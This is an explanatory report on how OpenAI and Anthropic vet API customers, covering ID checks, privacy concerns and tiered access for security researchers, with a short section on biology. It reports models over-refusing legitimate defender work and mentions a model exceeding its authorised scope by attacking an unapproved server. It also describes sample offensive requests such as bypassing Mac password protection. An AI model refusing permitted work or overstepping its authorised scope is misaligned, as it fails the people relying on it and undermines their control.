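OpenAI's published guidelines may also have deterred some developers from applying. Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines* advised developers to follow them to improve their chances of approval. Someone planning a bulk tweet generator could learn from the guidelines in early 2021 that OpenAI did not allow it, and then had little reason to submit a video and a LinkedIn profile. They could still lie on the form, or skip it as Rohrer did.

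AI Dungeon is the best evidence that OpenAI's review was a weak test, although it is only one case. OpenAI said in March 2021 that it reviewed every app and approved only responsible ones, so the game had presumably passed. A reviewer who spent longer on it might have required a filter sooner, but OpenAI's own filter was poor at the time, so it is unclear how much an earlier filter would have helped.

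The approval rate also does not show which apps improved during the review. OpenAI could ask for more information before deciding, and it required safeguards such as user verification. If the bicycle shop added a log-in and a limit on message length to get approved, its bot would count as an ordinary approval, even though the review had made it safer. A high rejection rate would not have proved that the review worked either, because many rejections might have been for practical faults, as at Facebook.

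OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to choose between these explanations, though it said in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. The most useful figures would have been the number of applications, the reasons for rejection, the changes reviewers required and the share of approved apps that later caused trouble. OpenAI could also have kept reviewing a random sample of new apps after November 2022 and compared their record with that of the other new apps.

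The burden on developers is equally hard to measure. A two-day wait is short, but the rules kept changing while people built their products. OpenAI lists nine changes to its usage guidelines and review process between February 2021 and November 2022. In the forum thread on chatbots, one developer said a change had made their app unacceptable halfway through development. If that developer gave up without applying, OpenAI's approval rate would not include them, just as it does not include spammers who were deterred from applying.

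OpenAI has since brought back advance approval for narrower groups of products. In December 2025 it invited developers to submit apps that run inside ChatGPT, and it reviews these apps before publishing them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Since 20 November 2026 its policies have also included approval requirements for "model-access intermediaries" (OpenAI, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). An ordinary business building its own product on the API, like the bicycle shop, can still launch without waiting for a reviewer.

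## ID checks on API customers since 2025

After OpenAI stopped reviewing apps before launch, it knew its API customers mostly from the details they entered at sign-up and the requests they sent. It also screened new accounts against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, using software from the identity-checking company Persona, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). But this screening can miss a sanctioned person who signs up under someone else's name. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some customers to prove who they were.

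### Verified Organization status

OpenAI called the new status Verified Organization. To get it, someone had to show a government ID from a country OpenAI supported. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could verify about four a year. The ID identified a person but did not show that the organisation existed.

The status unlocked parts of OpenAI's newest models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. The restrictions on unverified organisations depended on their usage tier, a level from 1 to 5 that rose with spending. Those in tiers 1 to 3 could not use either model, according to a user's list in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Those in tiers 4 and 5 could use both, but could not stream o3's answers (receive the text as the model writes it) or see summaries of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's help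 page, quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, confirmed both restrictions but said some organisations already had access without verifying.

OpenAI soon extended the ID requirement to its image generator, gpt-image-1. Its forum post *New GPT Image Model in the API* said that the requirement was meant to reduce abuse and that verification should take only a couple of minutes. The same model already powered image generation in ChatGPT, so the API check mainly restricted people who wanted to produce images automatically and in bulk.

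OpenAI explained in general terms that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules. It did not answer a reporter who asked which threats it had in mind, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published research on people using its models for surveillance and romance scams.

Preventing copying may have been another motive for the ID checks. A company can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build a rival. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft researchers had seen people they believed were connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill leading American models.

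The restriction on reasoning summaries fits this explanation. A summary of how a model reached its answer is useful to someone training a competing model. OpenAI withheld summaries even from the top tiers, which a customer buying millions of answers would quickly reach. The restriction on streaming is harder to explain, because the customer gets the same answer with or without it. One developer in the streaming thread complained that OpenAI had not justified treating streaming as a higher risk.

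OpenAI asked customers for ID when they wanted access to something restricted, which is usually a better time than at sign-up. But much of what it restricted was its newest models, which almost any developer might want. The share of bad actors among customers requesting access was therefore probably not much higher than among all customers, which removes much of the advantage of checking only some of them.

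### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI had separated its check on the organisation, called business verification, from its check on the person. Some products require one check and others require both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Buying advertising, for example, requires only business verification.

For business verification, the bicycle shop would give its legal name, its address, and possibly its tax or registration number and official documents. It would also describe its activities or how it plans to use OpenAI's models, and might have to show that the person applying is authorized to do so. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. This corrects the main weakness of the 2025 version, which could not distinguish a registered company from a name typed into a form.

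To verify their identity, the owner must photograph an original, physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national ID cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards. It refuses expired documents, student cards, photocopies, scans, temporary paper licences and digital IDs, even government-issued ones.

A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may get them blocked. Under the earlier 90-day limit, the shop's owner could have verified a second business three months later. The new rule makes it harder for one person to run many accounts, but it also affects freelancers who manage separate accounts for several clients, because each client now has to find someone else willing to show an ID. If an employee verifies the shop and then leaves, OpenAI has the identity of someone who no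 longer works there, and that person may be unable to verify another account or organisation.

OpenAI does not allow manual overrides of results, and it gives no further details about individual decisions. It lists common reasons for failure, such as a blurry photo or an organisation that does not meet its eligibility requirements. Some applicants can retry or appeal, but the only way to find out is from the notice they receive.

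Customers who are refused verification keep the access they already have. This is probably the most useful protection in the rules, since a failed scan will not take a shop's existing bot offline. But it becomes less useful as models age, because a shop that fails in 2026 keeps using its older models while verified competitors move to better ones.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced identity verification in April 2026, also using Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may have to verify when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. These categories are so broad that a customer can't predict whether or when Anthropic will ask. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that the company had not said what share of users would face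 the check.

Anthropic accepts similar documents to OpenAI and also refuses digital IDs. It first described a check on individuals only, but has since added business verification, which requires an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, plus a photo ID from the person applying. Anthropic does not say on its help page whether API customers will have to do this.

Anthropic added ID scans, selfies and facial measurements to the data its privacy policy covers from 8 July 2026. The change applied only to the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals, not to the Claude Developer Platform, where businesses get API access, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. A spokesperson said the checks would reach only a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates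 privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

For a flagged user, an ID check can be better than an immediate ban. It may clear up a mistake about the user's age or identity, but it is a poor way to appeal an accusation of misuse, because someone wrongly flagged for writing malware can't disprove the accusation by confirming their name.

Anthropic is more forgiving than OpenAI when a scan fails. Users get several attempts and can try a different ID, and if those fail they can ask for help through a form. Anthropic can also look at the verification record when it reviews an appeal. However, it does not promise on its help page that people who fail will keep their existing access.

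Anthropic can still ban users after they pass an ID check, and it has a separate appeal form for them. Its earlier list of reasons for such bans included being under 18, which the date of birth on an ID may show, and opening an account from an unsupported location.

Large companies often also need to check the identity of their own staff. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets a customer connect model access to its employees' usual log-in system, so the company can see which employee is using the model. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's ID check was simpler but less suited to large companies. A large company could reasonably want both, because OpenAI's check identifies the person who vouched for the company but is not much help in finding out which employee sent a request.

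### Failed checks and refusals

Both companies exclude people who have no acceptable physical document. In the streaming thread, a developer in Poland said that he had only digital versions of his ID card and driving licence, and that OpenAI would not accept a photo of either. This is one person's account, but the rules would exclude anyone in his position, even though a government issued both documents.

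Nationality can also be a problem. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify a developer who lived elsewhere. OpenAI does not offer its API in Russia, but that doesn't settle whether it accepts Russian documents from people abroad. Another user replied that OpenAI's help page amounted to advice to try it and see. Trying is risky because each person gets only one verification and may not be able to retry if it fails.

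Many complaints from 2025 concern software faults. These are anecdotes too:

- One developer's first scan failed because the licence was blurry. The link for a second attempt had expired, and the refresh button kept producing the same link.
- Another clicked the button to verify, paid an unexpected $5 charge and was refused without being asked for an ID, according to the thread *"Organization could not be verified"*.
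- A company said it had passed and used gpt-image-1 for months, then suddenly lost access and could not verify again. It described the problem in *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*.

Persona told one user to contact OpenAI about the verification process, but the user said OpenAI's support had not replied for days. When one company runs the check and another makes the decision, each can refer a stuck customer to the other.

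One customer complained that Persona had confirmed his ID in August 2025 but OpenAI had still refused him. He wrote in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that he got no reason and no second attempt, and would have to move his projects to a competitor. Persona may have established that the document was genuine and belonged to him, while OpenAI decided that he or his organisation was ineligible for some other reason. The refusal could also have been a mistake, and he had no way to find out which explanation was right.

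OpenAI has some reason to keep its criteria private, because a fraudster could learn from a detailed explanation what to change before the next attempt. That reason applies to risk screening but not to a blurred photo or an expired link. OpenAI could tell applicants whether the problem was the document, the organisation's eligibility or a technical fault without revealing much that a fraudster could use.

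The complaints don't show what share of customers fail verification. By August 2025, the thread *"Organization could not be verified"* had 41 replies and about 5,000 views, and the thread by customers who had failed after identity verification had 57 replies. Some people posted more than once, and customers who passed quickly had little reason to post. OpenAI's help page gives neither the number of applicants nor the share who fail.

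In 2026 OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted access for some users of Daybreak, its programme for vetted security work. It told the people it had emailed that they needed to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access. So even a customer who has passed a stricter check may have to repeat it because of an error by OpenAI.

### What happens to the ID and the selfie

Anthropic says Persona collects and holds the images, which Anthropic does not copy to its own systems. Anthropic is still the data controller, so it decides how the data may be used and how long it is kept. Persona also says that its customers control how it handles and deletes data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). For a developer worried about an old passport scan, the AI company's retention rules are therefore the first thing to check.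 Anthropic says it does not train models on the data and will share it outside its verification partners only when the law requires.

The selfie may be more sensitive than the ID document, because a person can replace a stolen passport but not their face. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, noted that the facial geometry template, a set of facial measurements, may count as biometric data under state privacy laws. Illinois protects this kind of data, according to the Miami Herald.

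In February 2026, security researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files, containing readable code for its web pages, on the open internet. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the files described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for negative news coverage. Persona's security director, Harris (2026), wrote in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had left the files visible on a test site that held no customer data, and that the company took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about it. He also admitted that Persona had no clear policy on whether such files could be public.

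The incident showed how much a verification company can check besides an ID, but it was not a leak of identity documents. Persona's chief executive said that the 269 checks were optional and that clients did not necessarily need them all. That is reasonable, since an employer's background check differs from an age check. But when an AI company sends a developer to Persona, the developer may not know which checks that company has chosen.

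In 2025 hackers stole the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord from 5CA, an outside firm. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its customer support or trust and safety teams. Appeals help people whom an automated check wrongly rejects, but they can create another collection of sensitive documents that more employees can open. Anthropic's staff view the record on Persona's platform, which reduces this risk but requires Persona to keep the record for as long as an appeal might need it.

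Deleting all ID data immediately would protect privacy best but would prevent a provider from recognising someone it had already verified or banned. OpenAI needs some record of who has reached its limit of one organisation per person to enforce that limit. The record could be a code computed from the document number, which is much less data than a passport scan and a selfie, but someone who renewed their passport would then look like a new person.

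An ID check also ends whatever anonymity a developer had. A payment card already reveals something about its owner, but verification can link a legal name and a face to an account and its prompts. Most businesses won't mind, but a journalist investigating a government or someone building a tool for dissidents might mind a great deal, especially since a court can order a company to hand over its records. In the thread about OpenAI's image model, one developer vowed never to verify and to move to competitors and open-source models. Another user thought some friction was sensible because image generation could otherwise get out of hand.

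### What a provider learns from an ID

A successful check gives the provider a real person's name from which to start investigating if something goes wrong. Sean McHale, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, compared OpenAI's check to the identity rules for cryptocurrency exchanges and thought it could help track people who misuse the models.

The check also makes it harder to return after a ban. Without it, a banned customer may need only a new email address and card. Under OpenAI's current rule, they need another person with an acceptable ID who hasn't already used it, and possibly that person's face. This is an obstacle for a lone scammer and a bigger one for anybody running a large network of false accounts. It is a much smaller obstacle for a company that wants to copy a model and has a hundred employees with passports. The check also doesn't stop a thief who takes over an account that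 has already passed. Litan gave this as a reason to watch for abnormal activity, and warned that relying on a "front-door lock" would create a false sense of security.

A provider cannot tell from an ID what its owner plans to do. OpenAI does ask about intended use in its business check, but applicants can lie there as easily as on any other form. Neither check measures competence, so the shop's owner could pass both and still leave the chat window open to strangers.

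People who use a developer's app have not shown anyone their ID, and OpenAI knows them at most by a safety identifier. An account owner can retry an ID scan, but a user whom OpenAI blocks by mistake has no similar way to try again, because OpenAI has said that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

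## Extra access for vetted security and biology researchers

Security researchers often want a model to do work that it refuses to do for almost everyone else, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic run special programmes for these researchers, with stricter checks than a passport scan.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Suppose a hospital's security team hears that its email server may have a vulnerability, a flaw that could let an outsider in. Repairing the server means taking it offline, so the team first wants to know whether the flaw is real. An engineer gives a model the relevant code and asks it to confirm that the flaw is exploitable. The most convincing proof is an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal who wanted to hold the hospital to ransom could send the same code and request to get that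 program.

Dual-use requests serve defence and attack equally well. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it.

A provider that refuses everyone keeps the exploit from the criminal but leaves the hospital unsure whether it is vulnerable. Anthropic's generally available models come close to this policy. Their safeguards "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They still review code and fix known flaws, so the bicycle shop could have Claude check its website without special approval. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) noted that OpenAI's ordinary models also block most cybersecurity prompts.

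Since the wording of a request can't establish its purpose, both companies began asking who sent it. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence that they are trustworthy and the access they have, as well as on the model. In security, a provider can also ask whether the system's owner has consented to the test. Honest testers have this consent, usually in writing.

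### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or days. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited number of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

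The next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went to a smaller group of highly vetted defenders. OpenAI still blocked requests for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. OpenAI then made Trusted Access part of a larger set of security products called Daybreak, and in August divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

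The tiers deal with two obstacles. Software outside the model screens requests and can block, slow or reroute them. The model may also decline a request that passes this screening, because OpenAI trained it to. Daybreak Blue removed the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version trained to decline less often.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a log-in. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the screening on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test did not cover the more routine defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in.

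One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who has them may not need a password. GPT-5.6 Cyber agreed to help, and the other models refused. The prompt gave no reason for the request and didn't mention a client or contract. When a model answers such a request, OpenAI relies almost entirely on its checks of the customer and on whatever its monitoring catches.

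### Who gets what from Daybreak

Adults can apply for Daybreak Blue as individuals, and companies and governments can apply for either tier. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security work, the organisation and the account it plans to use. Signing a large contract does not guarantee approval. Facebook, by contrast, once considered being more lenient with developers who bought enough advertising.

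The benefits depend on the model:

| Model | No Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
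| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, it offered both to approved individuals, but it now accepts only organisations for Red, although a few individuals have access as an exception. An independent researcher therefore gets fewer refusals on older models but faces the standard safeguards on the newest ones. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue members fewer refusals on Astra as well. Until it does, the programme falls short of its stated aim in April of serving legitimate defenders "large and small".

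After a company is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and anyone using the API has to select it in each request. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug therefore keeps the usual safeguards, even if the company's security team has Red.

To use GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, customers need separate approval and a verified security setup, which includes the list of permitted network addresses. OpenAI reported that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research software, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026). OpenAI rates the new model's hacking ability as Critical on its risk scale, one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI first gave access to a select group of Red customers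 and plans to include the rest later.

### Hardware keys

Individuals in Daybreak must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it hard for anyone else to log in later. A thief who tricks a researcher into revealing a password still needs the device.

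OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, because the user could copy or sync it, and it also rejects at least two models of hardware key. A user who removes their key loses access to Daybreak and has to verify their identity again, with no guarantee of getting back in. Someone who loses all their log-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because support staff can't bypass the protection.

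That seems harsh, but a support worker who can restore an account for its owner can also be tricked into restoring it for a thief. The key protects honest users whose accounts are targeted, but does little about dishonest users, who can give it to someone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began by choosing organisations itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without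 detecting the problem.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to a group of large companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic expected other developers, possibly including less careful ones, to build similar models before long, and wanted software flaws fixed first.

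A good argument for starting with so few partners is that when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so the bicycle shop gets some protection without using the model. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic invited roughly 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October the total had passed 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The later figure isn't limited to serious flaws, so it doesn't show a tenfold increase in those. Neither figure shows how many flaws had been fixed.

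A provider that hand-picks who gets access has a great deal of influence over a whole industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among the launch partners, so any competitor left off the list started months behind. If access were instead granted through an application with published criteria, that competitor would at least know what it needed to do to qualify.

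In June, Anthropic also released a version for everyone else, Claude Fable 5, which offered much of the same capability but blocked dual-use security work. Dianne Penn, who ran product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected. A US government order soon interrupted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to the preview.

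### The Cyber Verification Program

Security professionals whose work the safeguards blocked could already apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which originally had one level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. According to Cycode, a security company in the programme, Anthropic blocked prohibited uses such as writing ransomware for everyone, but could let approved customers do risky work that had a clear defensive purpose.

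On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Two of the tiers cover penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points, and red teaming, in which a group imitates a real attacker. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
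|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Testing critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

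Six months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 50 partners, an individual bug hunter could apply to use it and might get an answer in two days. Anthropic gives individuals a top model and blocks different requests depending on their access tier. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't give individuals its specialist models and leaves the normal safeguards on its newest general ones. Even at the highest tier, Anthropic blocks requests for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference or physical damage.

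To get **Defense Access**, a person or business must be verified, describe their security work and promise to follow certain security practices. One is to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys, and organisations will have to use log-ins that resist phishing.

**Red Team Access** requires evidence of offensive security work. A company's own red team must document its security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI's identity check for GPT-3 in 2020 included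 a LinkedIn profile.

Applicants must promise that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network connections. Anthropic can enforce some of its requirements in software. For example, customers can't activate the higher tiers in its developer console until they turn API keys off. But Anthropic can't see from the console whether a background check took place.

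**Specialized Access** is for the few teams that test systems whose failure could endanger many people. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most grid operators need help only with defense. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government" and is moving the Glasswing members into this tier. It doesn't say how much weight the government's opinion carries. A European grid operator that applied would be letting a foreign government help decide whether it can use the model to test its own equipment.

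The user caps keep the number of people with the riskiest access small enough to monitor closely. In the developer console, every administrator counts towards the cap, and a customer that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. A company can hold several tiers at once, so a bank might put 20 people in Specialized Access and the rest of its security staff in Defense Access.

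Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their prompts and answers so that staff can review traffic that its software flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without storage. Participants have reason to dislike retention, since their prompts may describe unfixed flaws, and a collection of those would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles storage separately from Daybreak approval, which doesn't include an exemption from it.

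A rejected applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and any lower tier it qualifies for, and can reapply with better evidence after seven days. OpenAI is more restrictive with failed Daybreak applicants, limiting retries and explanations much as it does in its ordinary ID check.

### Selling products built on the extra access

A company that gets extra access for its own security team may also want to build that access into a product it sells. The provider would then have vetted the company but not its customers, who may include people the provider was trying to exclude.

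OpenAI deals with this by banning the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products and any resale or sharing of access. If a company wants to sell a product or service, OpenAI directs it to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Partners can put approved capabilities into products with limited functions, or have their own trained staff use the model and give customers the results. OpenAI names 20 partners, mostly large security and technology companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare and IBM. Applicants fill in a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose ideas it thinks are a good fit, then helps them build and test the product. Its page for partners lists no minimum qualifications or target review time, so a small developer can't tell whether applying is worth the effort.

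Anthropic publishes clearer rules. It requires separate approval for each service or product, and sorts them by how much control the customer has over the model:

- In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude for a customer, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a constrained product, customers use software built for defence but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these too, but only with Defense Access and data retention.
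- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as one where customers can type prompts. Anthropic does not accept these yet.

The rules draw a distinction similar to the one OpenAI made in 2020 between constrained and open-ended GPT-3 apps, but for a much narrower group of products. Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026). It considers direct access to a model the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who can only receive a suggested repair cannot ask for an exploit.

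For example, a developer might sell a tool that scans a customer's code overnight and gives the customer a list of repairs. The model's instructions are the same for every user. If the developer adds a chat box for follow-up questions, the product becomes unconstrained and Anthropic will not approve it. Many customers would find the chat box useful, so leaving it out has a commercial cost.

A constrained product can still help an attacker. If someone uploads another company's code to the scanner, the list of repairs also shows where that company's software is weak, though this is much less useful than a finished exploit. The developer would have to check that customers own the code or have permission to scan it, and the provider usually can't do that check.

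A customer of an outside platform that runs on Claude can also apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access, using a link from the platform, and then use that approval there. Anthropic therefore vets the end user directly, which solves much of the problem of not knowing who the platform's customers are. But each customer has to apply, so this approach suits a tool for professional testers better than a product for thousands of small shops.

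Some members describe uses that fit these limits. Escape, which sells offensive testing tools, says the programme gives it access for research. Cymulate, another security company, uses Anthropic's models to improve its platform and says its customers do not interact with the models directly.

### Example: a small penetration-testing firm

Suppose five testers run a firm, registered 18 months ago, that breaks into clients' systems with their permission and writes reports on what it finds. They want Claude to write exploits during these tests, so they need Red Team Access.

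The firm would qualify to apply fairly easily if it had an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Without any of these, it has to supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
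- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The certifications are probably the strongest evidence, because Anthropic can check them with the issuers. A report with the client's name blacked out is harder to confirm. A firm that opened eight months ago would fail the registration rule, however skilled its staff, unless it had one of the alternative proofs. It might qualify sooner by discovering a new flaw and getting public credit for it than by waiting four months.

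An administrator applies from the firm's API account with a government ID and the company's details. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while Anthropic considers the rest of its request. Anthropic's target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but it says high demand is causing longer waits.

Even then, the firm can't use Claude's extra capabilities for its main business. Red Team Access covers work on the firm's own systems, and work for clients needs separate approval as a managed service. The firm has to explain who will operate the model and what clients will receive, name a security contact and get a company officer to sign off. This review adds about a week. If the firm waits for its tier before applying, the whole process takes at least three weeks if reviews meet their target times, and it currently takes longer.

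The firm can then sell a penetration test in which its staff use Claude and check the report before sending it. It still can't give clients a chat window to ask the model about their results, or send them the model's unedited output. It also can't turn its method into a product that attacks a client's network automatically, because Anthropic accepts constrained products only for defensive work. If it sells either product anyway, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

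OpenAI's rules are harder for this firm to interpret. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, as in an ordinary penetration test. But it also restricts Daybreak to internal use and places managed services in the partner programme. The firm would be wise to get a written answer from OpenAI before using Daybreak for a client.

### Blocked defenders and approved misusers

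Defenders complain that safeguards block legitimate work, and the companies agree. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false alarms, but neither company has said what rate of false alarms real customers face.

Approved researchers can still have legitimate requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI provided specifically for vetted defenders, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test. Researchers had complained about persistent refusals, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Cyber addressed this. Its 95% completion rate helps honest researchers, but it would also help a dishonest one who had passed the checks just as much.

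Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share accepted, the number of good applicants turned away or the number of approved users who later misused their access. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A few removals among thousands of members would suggest that vetting works reasonably well, provided the companies monitor closely enough to notice misuse.

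The evidence that vetted customers benefit is stronger. It includes the Glasswing discoveries and a statement from the security firm SpecterOps, which told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to complete work that earlier models had not finished after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published the statement to promote the model, so the result probably isn't typical.

Identity checks can't prevent the damage an honest customer can cause if the model goes beyond what the customer authorised. For example, a tester might authorise an attack on one server, and the model might then attack another. OpenAI says models with fewer safeguards carry added risk from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model acts against the intentions of its user or developer. It advises customers to keep such models away from live systems and the open internet, and encourages them to use software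 that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its November announcement, OpenAI says it trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

### Biology

Dual-use requests are at least as difficult in biology, as Wybitul's antibody example illustrates. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that providers of biological AI tools copy the layered checks banks use. The paper mainly covers specialised models that design proteins or predict their structure.

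They argue that filters work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. People can get around a filter that looks for forbidden words. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens, but it cannot catch a dangerous design unlike any of them. Predicting directly whether a design is toxic or infectious would require scientific advances that may never come. It is easier to check whether the user works in a real laboratory.

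The proposal has three tiers, all of which apply to every user. First, a university, company or other research institution vouches for the scientist and the planned use, and the provider decides which institutions to trust. Next, software screens the designs the model produces. Finally, the provider monitors use over months for patterns that don't fit the scientist's declared work. A person has to review the evidence before the provider suspends anyone.

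The declared purpose makes the imperfect screening more useful. If a scientist working on an influenza vaccine generates something that looks like a viral protein, the software flags it and a reviewer lets the work continue. If the same design came from someone who said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy, the reviewer would investigate more closely.

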